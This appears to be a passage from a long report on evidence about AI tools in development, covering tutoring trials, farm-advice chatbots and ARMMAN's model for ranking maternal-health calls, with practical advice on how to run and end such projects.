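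A 2023 trial in Ghana tested Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp, with 637 children aged 8 to 14. The children with Rori had a phone for an hour a week. Their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points, compared with 2.12 for the others, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. But a quarter of the children dropped out of the study because they attended school irregularly, so the result is weak evidence about the children who most often miss lessons.

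Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a stricter test in Sierra Leone, which ran from October to December 2025 in 48 maths classes with 1,763 pupils at 12 government-supported schools. Half of the classes spent two of their four weekly maths periods on Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that asks pupils questions instead of giving them the answers. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and 3.0 Pro for the last three.

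The sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so the pupils did not get extra maths time. The researchers gave the teachers in both groups the same training, so training can't explain the difference in results. The AI classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, which would take an average pupil to about the 60th percentile, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google helped to run this trial of its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, 1,637 pupils took part at the end and 1,423 had results from both tests.

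Pupils used the tool far more than Google and Fab AI had expected. The team knew that only about 5 per cent of people typically take up a new tool voluntarily, but 69 per cent of these pupils completed the planned 12 hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's appeal, because the pupils used it in class and their teacher had planned the lesson around it.

Pupils could also have used the AI to avoid learning. De Simone and colleagues cite a Turkish study in which an AI helped pupils in maths but could harm their learning when they used it as a crutch. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied this with 211 American undergraduates, who had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use GPT-4o scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test right afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later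 without AI. The gains lasted among students who asked the AI to explain things and faded among the few who had it write for them. The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. In Sierra Leone, pupils mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5 per cent of their conversations with Gemini, perhaps because their teachers set the tasks.

### Advice for farmers

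Agriculture has many AI projects but hardly any finished trials. Digital Green, the non-profit that made the farming videos in Karnataka, now offers FarmerChat, an app that answers farmers' questions. 60 Decibels, a survey company, asked FarmerChat users whether they remembered the advice and what they had done about it. About 10 per cent reported a problem, usually technical, and some said the answers were too long or complicated. The survey can help identify faults in the app, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the app increased harvests.

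*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports on five similar services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In a survey of 800 farmers, users were highly satisfied, but the teams struggled with speech in local languages, the feature that was supposed to set AI apart from the telecentre. Spoken answers took too long to arrive. Hosting the system inside the country helped, though not consistently. Speech recognition and translation for less common languages were hard to fit together, and non-standard spellings caused further errors. Staff also had to collect, check and update the farming information by hand.

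Where conversation with an AI works, it can hold people's attention better than a screen full of data. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a small project that put sensors in farmers' fields. For the first 15 days the farmers could see the readings on a dashboard, and most had stopped looking by the second week. For the next 15 days a WhatsApp chatbot explained the readings and told them, for example, when to water their cotton, and they used it almost daily. The chatbot always came second, so the farmers may have used it more because they were used to the project by then, and 15 days is too short to tell whether the novelty would wear off.

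Better evidence is on its way. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of FarmerChat in Nakuru County, Kenya, with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages:

| Villages | What farmers get |
|---|---|
| 150 | Nothing new |
| 150 | FarmerChat on their phones, with help to install it and ask questions |
| 150 | A short video of a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions |
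| 150 | Both |

The trial runs until March 2027. It treats motivation, as well as knowledge, as a possible obstacle. Some earlier evidence supports this, as Baul and colleagues estimated larger gains in the Bihar video trial where the videos also presented role models. Because the team helps farmers download the app and phrase their questions, the trial can't show what the app does for farmers without that help.

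A second trial is under way in Ethiopia. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (AEA RCT Registry) describes three groups of villages. In the first, farm advisers learn to use FarmerChat. In the second, they also introduce it to farmers. The third carries on as before. The trial should show whether AI makes advisers more useful, but not whether it could replace them, because no village gets the app without a trained adviser.

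### Did AI narrow or widen the gaps?

| Trial | AI | Average effect | Who gained more | Human support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan entrepreneurs | GPT-4 | None detected | Strong businesses; weak ones lost | Owners chose and applied the advice themselves |
| Penda Health | GPT-4o | Better notes, no detectable change in treatment failure | No clear difference between patient groups | Trained officers, audits and feedback |
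| Nigeria, English | GPT-4 | +0.31 standard deviations | Girls, stronger pupils and better-off pupils | Teachers in every session |
| Ghana, maths | Rori | +0.36 standard deviations | Unknown for irregular attenders | Phone time at school |
| Sierra Leone, maths | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro | +0.26 standard deviations | Stronger pupils | Teachers planned and led the lessons |

In all three trials that compared people by how well they were doing at the start, those who started stronger gained more. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior maths skill. Applying this to the average gain suggests that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and one who started equally far below average gained about 0.06.

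Not all gaps between other groups widened. In the Nigerian trial, girls started behind boys but gained more. These trials also took place in countries where most children leave school with weak skills, so a tool that helps the best pupils in Port Loko most can widen the gap within their class while narrowing the gap between them and pupils in Europe. Whether a funder counts that as progress depends on which gap it cares about.

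The last column is only suggestive evidence that AI works when people support it, because none of the five trials gave the same AI to some people with support and to others without it. The two trials with teachers in charge had clear gains and the entrepreneurs, who had to manage alone, did not, but business profits and test scores are very different outcomes. Penda had the most support of all and no detectable effect on patients' health.

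The trials also leave out people who never get to use AI. The National reports that AI adoption is 24.7 per cent in wealthier countries and 14.1 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap is growing. The Center for Global Development's *AI for Global Development* says that use also varies sharply with income within countries. Researchers who hand out tablets or install apps give participants access before they start measuring.

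### Dennison and Vashistha's case for human support

In a 2026 essay for the news site Rest of World, "Why AI alone cannot fix social problems", Cornell researchers Deepak Varuvel Dennison and Aditya Vashistha accept that AI can raise productivity. According to Developments Today, they argue that putting AI into a poor community does not by itself solve its problems, because even a sophisticated tool needs human support, capable institutions and local accountability.

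They are particularly doubtful about the value of efficiency. A passage quoted in *AI is not a magic wand and it won’t fix your problems* argues that finishing tasks faster does not remove a public system's deeper constraints, so AI often treats symptoms rather than causes. For example, a clinic that writes its notes in half the time may still have no medicine. They also worry about who is harmed by mistakes, since the communities that AI projects most often choose are also the ones that badly designed projects are most likely to hurt.

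Practitioners have made similar arguments. *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach*, from the research charity Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a project with the Philippine education department that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. Much of the work is improving enrolment records and training officials to act on the predictions, because even perfect predictions don't help pupils whom nobody contacts. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* argues that, across whole economies, the shortages AI will most clearly relieve may not be the ones holding poor countries back, and that AI could worsen more basic problems such as weak institutions and lost export jobs.

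Even the happiest anecdote from Penda illustrates the essay's argument. An officer named Vyonne Njeri saw a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate, which she says she would have missed, and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. But somebody had to measure and record the heart rate first, and the warning would have done little good without the stethoscope, the specialist and the drugs.

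### The case against it

The best objection to the essay is that if funders insist on strong local support before they pay for AI, the places with the weakest institutions will get it last, even though they have the least expert help of any kind. Well-staffed clinics with good managers would help more than an app, but many places won't get them for decades.

Suppose a hundred farmers have the same crop disease. The district's one adviser has time to visit ten of them, always gives the right advice, and persuades eight to follow it. If 60 farmers can use a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, and half of them act on its answer, 27 treat their crop correctly and three treat it wrongly. The chatbot's advice is less accurate and a smaller share of farmers follow it, but it helps more than three times as many people as the adviser does.

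But the same example also supports Dennison and Vashistha. A perfect chatbot would raise the number of farmers helped from 27 to 30. A local person who got three-quarters of the users to act, instead of half, would raise it to about 40, even with the imperfect chatbot. She would also raise the number who act on wrong advice to four or five, unless she could spot the errors. As AI supplies more of the knowledge, more of the remaining gains come from people who help others use it, although they cost more than the software.

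A second objection is that human judgement can make AI less useful. At Penda, the panel approved of more than nine in ten of the AI's urgent recommendations but fewer than three in ten of the officers' responses to them. Patients might have had better care if officers had followed the alerts more often, which would be a reason to give the AI more authority. But 42 in 1,000 alerts gave advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An officer can catch some of these, while a mother alone with a phone may not. How far to trust the AI should depend on how often it is wrong compared with how often its users wrongly overrule it, and both rates will change as models improve.

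Dennison and Vashistha's argument also depends on what they mean by support. If it includes any help at any point, no result could contradict them, which was also the problem with Toyama's thesis. If they mean that AI fails without trained staff and a capable organisation, a trial could prove them wrong by showing that a good AI service works when given directly to people who have neither. The Kenyan FarmerChat trial comes closest to this test, although it gives farmers some help with the app at the start.

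Having AI draft work for experts to check falls between replacing experts and giving them a tool, and it might satisfy both sides for now. Noora Health, a charity working in India, Bangladesh and Indonesia, receives health questions from families on WhatsApp. According to The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*, the charity's AI flags urgent cases and drafts replies to simple questions, and clinicians check the drafts before sending them. Nurses answer faster and have more time for difficult cases. This lets scarce staff help more families while remaining responsible for the replies, but it still requires some staff. In a discussion at the Center for Global Development, a speaker raised the case of a maternity clinic whose only nurse is away on training. Another replied that AI could fill such gaps to some extent, but that one should also ask why the nurse is absent.

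### Which part of amplification survives

Toyama's strongest claim, that technology cannot supply a skill people lack, no longer holds for explaining and diagnosing. The adaptive software in Rajasthan had already weakened it, but that software could only assign exercises from a prepared collection. General-purpose models can teach several subjects or check a diagnosis without anyone building a new program for each. In Sierra Leone, teachers said that Gemini had also extended their own knowledge, so they, as well as their pupils, may have gained some of the missing skill.

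The thesis still holds for what happens after people receive the advice. Kenyan entrepreneurs needed judgement to choose from a list of suggestions, Penda's officers needed a reason to change a plan they had already made, and the baby with the heart defect needed a specialist. In the telecentre years, people lacked the skills to operate the machine and understand what it showed. With AI, they more often lack the ability to decide what to do and the means to do it, which training in computer skills won't provide.

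His prediction that the better prepared gain more also holds in some of these trials, but this looks like a result of design choices rather than a law of technology. Mindspark tested each pupil and chose exercises at that pupil's level, and the weakest gained as much as the strongest. In Sierra Leone, pupils asked a chatbot typed questions about a lesson meant for the whole class. A pupil who reads badly, or who doesn't know what she has misunderstood, will get less from that. Google and Fab AI suspect that reading, digital skills and motivation held weaker pupils back. They write that a model that is more accurate or explains better will not close the gap by itself, and that their next trials will examine which kinds of tutoring help pupils who start behind.

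## How would a team put the lessons into practice?

The Indian charity ARMMAN, which works with mothers and young children, took an AI research project further than most partner organisations do. Its staff used a model every week to decide which women to phone, and researchers ran three field trials of such models. The project followed much of ICTD's advice, but it had advantages that few charities have.

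### The women who stopped listening

ARMMAN's mMitra service, started in 2013, phones pregnant women and new mothers with free recorded health advice in the language and at the time they choose. Each message lasts a minute or two and fits the stage of the pregnancy or the baby's age. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and that about 22 per cent drop out within three months.

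A call from a health worker can bring a woman back to the program, but ARMMAN's staff had time to phone only a few hundred women a week, out of many thousands. Researchers from Google and Harvard worked with the charity to decide which women the staff should call.

Their first model predicted who was likely to drop out. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that such a model can flag a very large group and gives staff no way to set priorities from week to week. Staff also need to know whom a call would help, and it may not help the woman most likely to drop out.

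### How the model ranks mothers

The team switched to a "restless bandit", a mathematical model named after slot machines. The player can pull only a few levers at a time, and the machines keep changing even when nobody plays them. Each machine represents a woman, and each pull represents a phone call. A woman counts as listening in a given week if she hears more than 30 seconds of at least one message.

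For each woman the model estimates how likely she is to listen next week, with and without a call. A simplified calculation shows why this gives a different order from a drop-out prediction. If staff can call a woman only once, then:

extra weeks of listening = rise in her chance of listening next week ÷ (1 − (chance that she keeps listening − chance that she returns by herself))

The first part is the immediate effect of the call, and the division accounts for how long that effect lasts. The numbers below are invented. All three women have stopped listening.

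| Woman | Listens next week without a call | Listens next week after a call | Keeps listening from week to week | Extra weeks from one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 90% | 1.5 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 70% | 0.33 |
| C | 2% | 4% | 90% | 0.17 |

A drop-out model would rank C first, although a call would hardly change her chance of coming back. Calling would raise A's and B's chances equally, but B would probably come back anyway, so staff should phone A.

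The real system gives each woman a score called the Whittle index, and staff phone the women with the highest scores. To calculate the score, the system assumes a reward for each week that staff don't call her. Her score is the smallest reward at which calling and not calling her are equally good.

Most women had never had a call from staff, so the researchers couldn't estimate these chances for each woman. Instead, they sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups by listening behaviour and trained a program to predict a new woman's group from details such as her age, education and income. With 40 groups and two states (listening or not), there were only 80 possible scores. The team could calculate them all in advance, so the charity did not need powerful computers.

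A drawback of the ranking is that it can concentrate calls on a few groups. In the first week of the trial, the model chose women only from the four groups, out of 40, that were most likely to respond. A charity that most wants to reach isolated women like C would have to build that aim into the model and check whether poorer or less educated women get fewer calls.

### What the trials found

The first trial began on 26 April 2021 with 23,003 women, whom the researchers divided at random into three groups. One group got no extra calls. In each of the other two, staff phoned about 225 women a week for seven weeks, in order of enrolment in one group and according to the model's output in the other. The callers did not know which group a woman was in.

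Listening usually declines over time. When each week's decline is added up, the group without calls lost 1,944 weeks of listening. Calling people in order of enrolment prevented 101 of these losses (5 per cent), and calling people chosen by the model prevented 622 (32 per cent). The two groups that were called received about 1,575 calls each, so each call added 0.4 weeks of listening with the model and 0.06 with enrolment order.

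The comparison with enrolment order matters most, because any charity can work through a list without AI. But the evidence for the model's advantage is weaker there than in the comparison with making no calls. If the model were no better than the list, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The equivalent chance for the comparison with making no calls was about one in 23.

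Verma and colleagues describe a second trial with 9,000 women, in which staff made 300 calls a week to each of two groups for six weeks. The model for one group was trained to predict women's listening as accurately as possible. The model for the other was trained to produce the rankings that would have led to the most listening in past data. The first model prevented 10 per cent of the losses in listening, and the second prevented 31 per cent.

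Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, re-examined this trial with a more sensitive method. They could not establish that the accurate model's calls helped on average, and the result for the other model was borderline. Staff had phoned 60 per cent of the women in each of the two groups, so the rankings had little room to affect who was called. For the other model, the calls in the early weeks, when staff phoned the women it ranked highest, clearly helped, and the benefit seemed to last for months. Ranking is therefore probably most useful to a charity that can reach only a small share of its users.

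More listening is useful only if it changes what women know or do. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested this with 34,453 women who enrolled between October and December 2023. Staff phoned about a third of the active women in the treatment group, and interviewers later asked women in both groups 23 questions. For women who enrolled in the first two months, the researchers highlight three differences:

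| Question | Without a call | With a call | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after the birth | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after the birth | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 77% | 84% | 0.008 |

These results are promising but not strong. With 23 questions, about one should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and two did. Women who enrolled in December showed no significant difference, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to their already listening more. The group with calls included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group included women who might not have. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

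The birth weight question, which Dasgupta and colleagues treat as a test of knowledge, seems to measure how many babies reached a healthy weight. In both groups, 99 per cent of women said they knew the weight, and an answer counted as correct if it was 2.5 kilograms or more. An effect on birth weight would be more important than one on knowledge if it held up in another trial, though it is harder to see how one phone call could cause it.

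### From routine use to a different service

The ranking system went into use in April 2022 under the name SAHELI, Hindi for a female friend. It produced a list at the start of each week, and an app divided the calls among health workers according to how much time each had. The researchers had expected it to serve a million women by the end of 2023, but it had served 350,000 by 2024.

Verma and colleagues say the project lasted until summer 2025. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026), which covers January to March, describes the charity's AI tools but does not mention the ranking model. By then mMitra had become a smaller service that follows high-risk pregnancies at 38 public health facilities in Mumbai and five hospitals in Pune. A model trained on data from the old mass service would need new data to suit these patients.

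Part of the old service's work moved to Kilkari, the Indian government's much larger programme of recorded calls, which ARMMAN has run with the health ministry for several years. ARMMAN's *mMitra* describes the smaller service as a testing ground for Kilkari, and says that Google DeepMind is developing models for Kilkari free of charge, which ARMMAN will use once the ministry approves them. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) describes one idea, learning what time of day women answer the phone.

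The project lasted about five years, including three in routine use, and probably ended because the service around it changed. Most projects do much worse, but this one would not count as sustainable if the test were whether the model still ran.

### What ARMMAN had that others lack

| Lesson | How the project followed it | Advantage that others may lack |
|---|---|---|
| People matter more than technology | The model chose whom to phone, and health workers did the talking | A call centre and trained staff already in place |
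| Projects need local ownership | ARMMAN kept the records, made the calls and limited how often staff could phone a woman | Long experience, a large budget and a partnership with the health ministry |
| Technology amplifies what exists | The model improved a service that already worked | Years of call records, and enough women for large trials |

An earlier trial, summarised in ARMMAN's *Research Studies*, had found that the recorded messages themselves improved mothers' knowledge and the care of their babies. Few charities can show this about a service before they add AI to it. ARMMAN also spent $7.2 million in the year to March 2026, so it could afford staff to work with researchers.

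Ownership was the least complete part of the project. Google's researchers saw only anonymised data, and ARMMAN's staff helped check the results. But outsiders designed the model, and the charity still relies on free help from Google DeepMind for the next model. Most of the people who measured the project's success had also built it.

### Before anyone builds a model

A team should first decide whether to start. If the underlying service doesn't work, a model that sends more people to it won't help them. The team should also ask what the staff would do differently if the predictions were perfect. If they lack the time, medicine or authority to act on them, the money would do more good elsewhere. Scoring the gaps between design and reality, as Heeks recommends, can reveal such problems before launch.

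Sometimes AI is the wrong tool. Kshirsagar and colleagues give the example of underwater cameras that identify fish. A model may recognise common species very well, but if the decision about a building project depends on a rare species, there may be too few pictures of it to train the model. The team should then collect data for longer or turn down the AI project.

The next decision is how to test demand, because people may be enthusiastic in a meeting about a tool they won't use. A team can make the first lists by hand with a simple rule, give them to the staff for a month, and count how many calls the staff make. If the staff ignore a sensible list, a better one probably won't change their minds. Asking the partner organisation to release two people for a few hours a week is also a better test than asking for a letter of support. Charging poor users is a worse test, since it tends to exclude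 the poorest.

Then the two sides should put their agreement in writing while they are still on good terms. It should cover at least these points:

- which records the partner will share, in what form, and who may see them
- who owns the code, the trained model and any new data
- who may publish the results, including bad ones
- who will maintain the system, and for how long
- what the outside team must hand over if it leaves early
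- how either side can stop the project

FAIR Forward found that access to government records often took much longer than both sides expected. In some cases it never came, because people had made wrong assumptions about what data the partner held. It advises securing access before the project starts. A team could also look at a sample of the real records before signing anything.

The people described in the data also need a say. In a forest-mapping project in Indonesia, FAIR Forward's partners asked local and indigenous communities for consent. The agreements ruled out sharing personal data, required the team to remove location tags, and let it publish the trained models.

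### During the pilot

The first thing a team delivers should be small and useful by itself. For ARMMAN, that was a weekly list of names. Kshirsagar and colleagues describe a project to count herd animals from satellite images, where identifying each animal was risky because the images were blurred and few were labeled. An estimate of herd density could meet the same conservation goal. Academic incentives discourage this approach because simple methods are harder to publish.

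Accuracy is the measure that AI researchers know best, and ARMMAN's second trial shows how misleading it can be. The model that its builders had trained for accuracy prevented a third as many losses as the one they had trained to choose well. A better set of measures would follow the chain from the computer to the person:

1. Do the staff open the list, and do they follow it?
2. Does it work better than the simplest rule they could use without AI?
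3. Does anything change for the people the service is meant to help?
4. Who gets less help than before?

ARMMAN's project measured the second and third carefully. It took four years to reach the third, from spring 2020 to the 2024 interviews, so a team with an 18-month grant should at least plan who will collect that evidence later.

### After the grant

By the end of the first year, the team should be able to name who will pay for the system in year three and from which budget. It should calculate the cost at full price, including work that researchers do for free and any free computing. If nobody can pay that, the team still has time to make the system cheaper, hand it to an organisation that already has the right staff, or plan an orderly end.

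The hardest decision is when to stop. Staff and researchers become attached to a system and can nearly always find a reason to give it another year. A team can avoid some of this by setting the conditions for stopping before launch, which matters more than the exact thresholds it picks. For a system like ARMMAN's, it might agree to go back to calling women in order of enrolment if the model does not clearly beat that order in a trial, if staff follow fewer than half of its suggestions, or if the service changes so much that the old data no longer apply.

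Stopping a project also takes work. Somebody has to tell the users, return or delete the data, and make sure the old way of working still exists. A charity that has thrown away its paper forms or lost its experienced staff can't easily go back.

### What the existing guides recommend

Most of this advice is not new. The Principles for Digital Development are nine short rules that funders and aid organisations published in 2014 and revised in 2024. The revision changed the first rule from "Design with the user" to "Design with people", dropped "Design for scale", and added rules on inclusion and on anticipating harm. These changes reflect the field's experience that a system can harm people who never use it. The rules are so general that almost any project can claim to follow them, and none covers when to stop a project.

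The 2014 manual from Catholic Relief Services is more practical because it puts the decisions in order. But it predates the current AI boom and gives little guidance on models that need retraining or suppliers that withdraw their models.

FAIR Forward's lessons are closest to the problems of AI. It found that hackathons, short contests in which teams build something from a dataset, rarely led to lasting products, even when it had helped to frame the question and senior officials attended the closing event. It now treats them as training and recommends contests of several months to a year, with further support for a few promising teams. It also learned to discuss ethics during development instead of afterwards. For example, a system for large farms may work badly for the small farmers who make up most of its users, and by the end of development it can be too late to correct this.

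### Does following the guidance help?

There is little direct evidence that applying these lessons improves a project's results. FAIR Forward's lessons come from its own projects, with no comparison group. The review by Dodson and colleagues relied on published articles, so it can't settle the question either. ARMMAN is a single case, and it attracts attention because it succeeded.

The general claim that a project following all of this advice will do better than one following little of it is untested, but parts of the advice have better support. The trials at ARMMAN show that comparing a model with a simple rule can change a team's conclusions. The 2025 aid cuts are good evidence for having more than one source of money.

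A funder could test cheaply whether extra preparation is worth the money. Suppose a foundation plans to support 60 projects but can pay for only 30 of them to spend three extra months visiting users, inspecting the data and writing an exit plan. It could choose the 30 by lottery, then visit all 60 projects three years after their grants ended and compare the two groups. With 60 projects it could detect only a large difference, but the guides imply that the difference is large.

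### The cost of waiting

Guides rarely mention that while a team holds workshops and negotiates contracts, people go without a tool that might already help them. A charity that makes 300 calls a week and waits six months to adopt a ranking like ARMMAN's would make 7,800 calls without it. At the rates of the first trial, that would mean about 2,600 fewer weeks of listening.

Whether to delay a launch for more testing depends on how likely a serious flaw is, how much harm it would do, and how quickly somebody would notice. Suppose a tool would help 1,000 people a month, so three more months of testing would mean 3,000 fewer months of help. If there is a one in five chance of a hidden flaw that would do enough harm to cancel out 20,000 months of help, testing avoids an expected loss of 4,000 months, which is more than the 3,000 lost by waiting, so the team should test first. If careful monitoring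 after launch would limit the harm to 5,000 months, the expected loss falls to 1,000, and the team should launch and monitor closely.

Deploying a model quickly can also waste effort. If the charity ARMMAN had put its first model, which predicted drop-outs, straight into use, its staff might have spent their limited time calling women who would not have benefited.

A team also has less need to choose between helping now and learning first when it cannot help everyone at once. ARMMAN could not have phoned all 23,003 women in its first trial, so choosing some of them by lottery did not reduce the number of calls. All the women still received their recorded messages and could ask for a call. Similarly, a team with 100 clinics and enough trainers for 20 can start in 20 clinics chosen at random while it keeps preparing for the rest.

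Language models have shortened the technical part of preparation. The charity ARMMAN used them to build a chatbot that answers nurse-midwives' questions about high-risk pregnancies. ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2025), for July to September, describes a pilot of the Telugu version with 46 nurse-midwives at two health centres in the state of Telangana. By March 2026, nurse-midwives were using it in 30 of the state's 33 districts. ARMMAN's chatbot for mothers grew from 20 users to more than 6,500 over the same period.

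This is far faster than the two years it took to put the ranking model into routine use, but the evidence is thinner. ARMMAN reports that the nurse-midwives' chatbot resolved 256 of 311 questions in the pilot, which does not show how many of the answers were medically correct. For the mothers' chatbot, ARMMAN planned to start tracking answer quality only after the launch. Waiting until then is reasonable with 20 users but much riskier with 6,500, many of them women with dangerous conditions.
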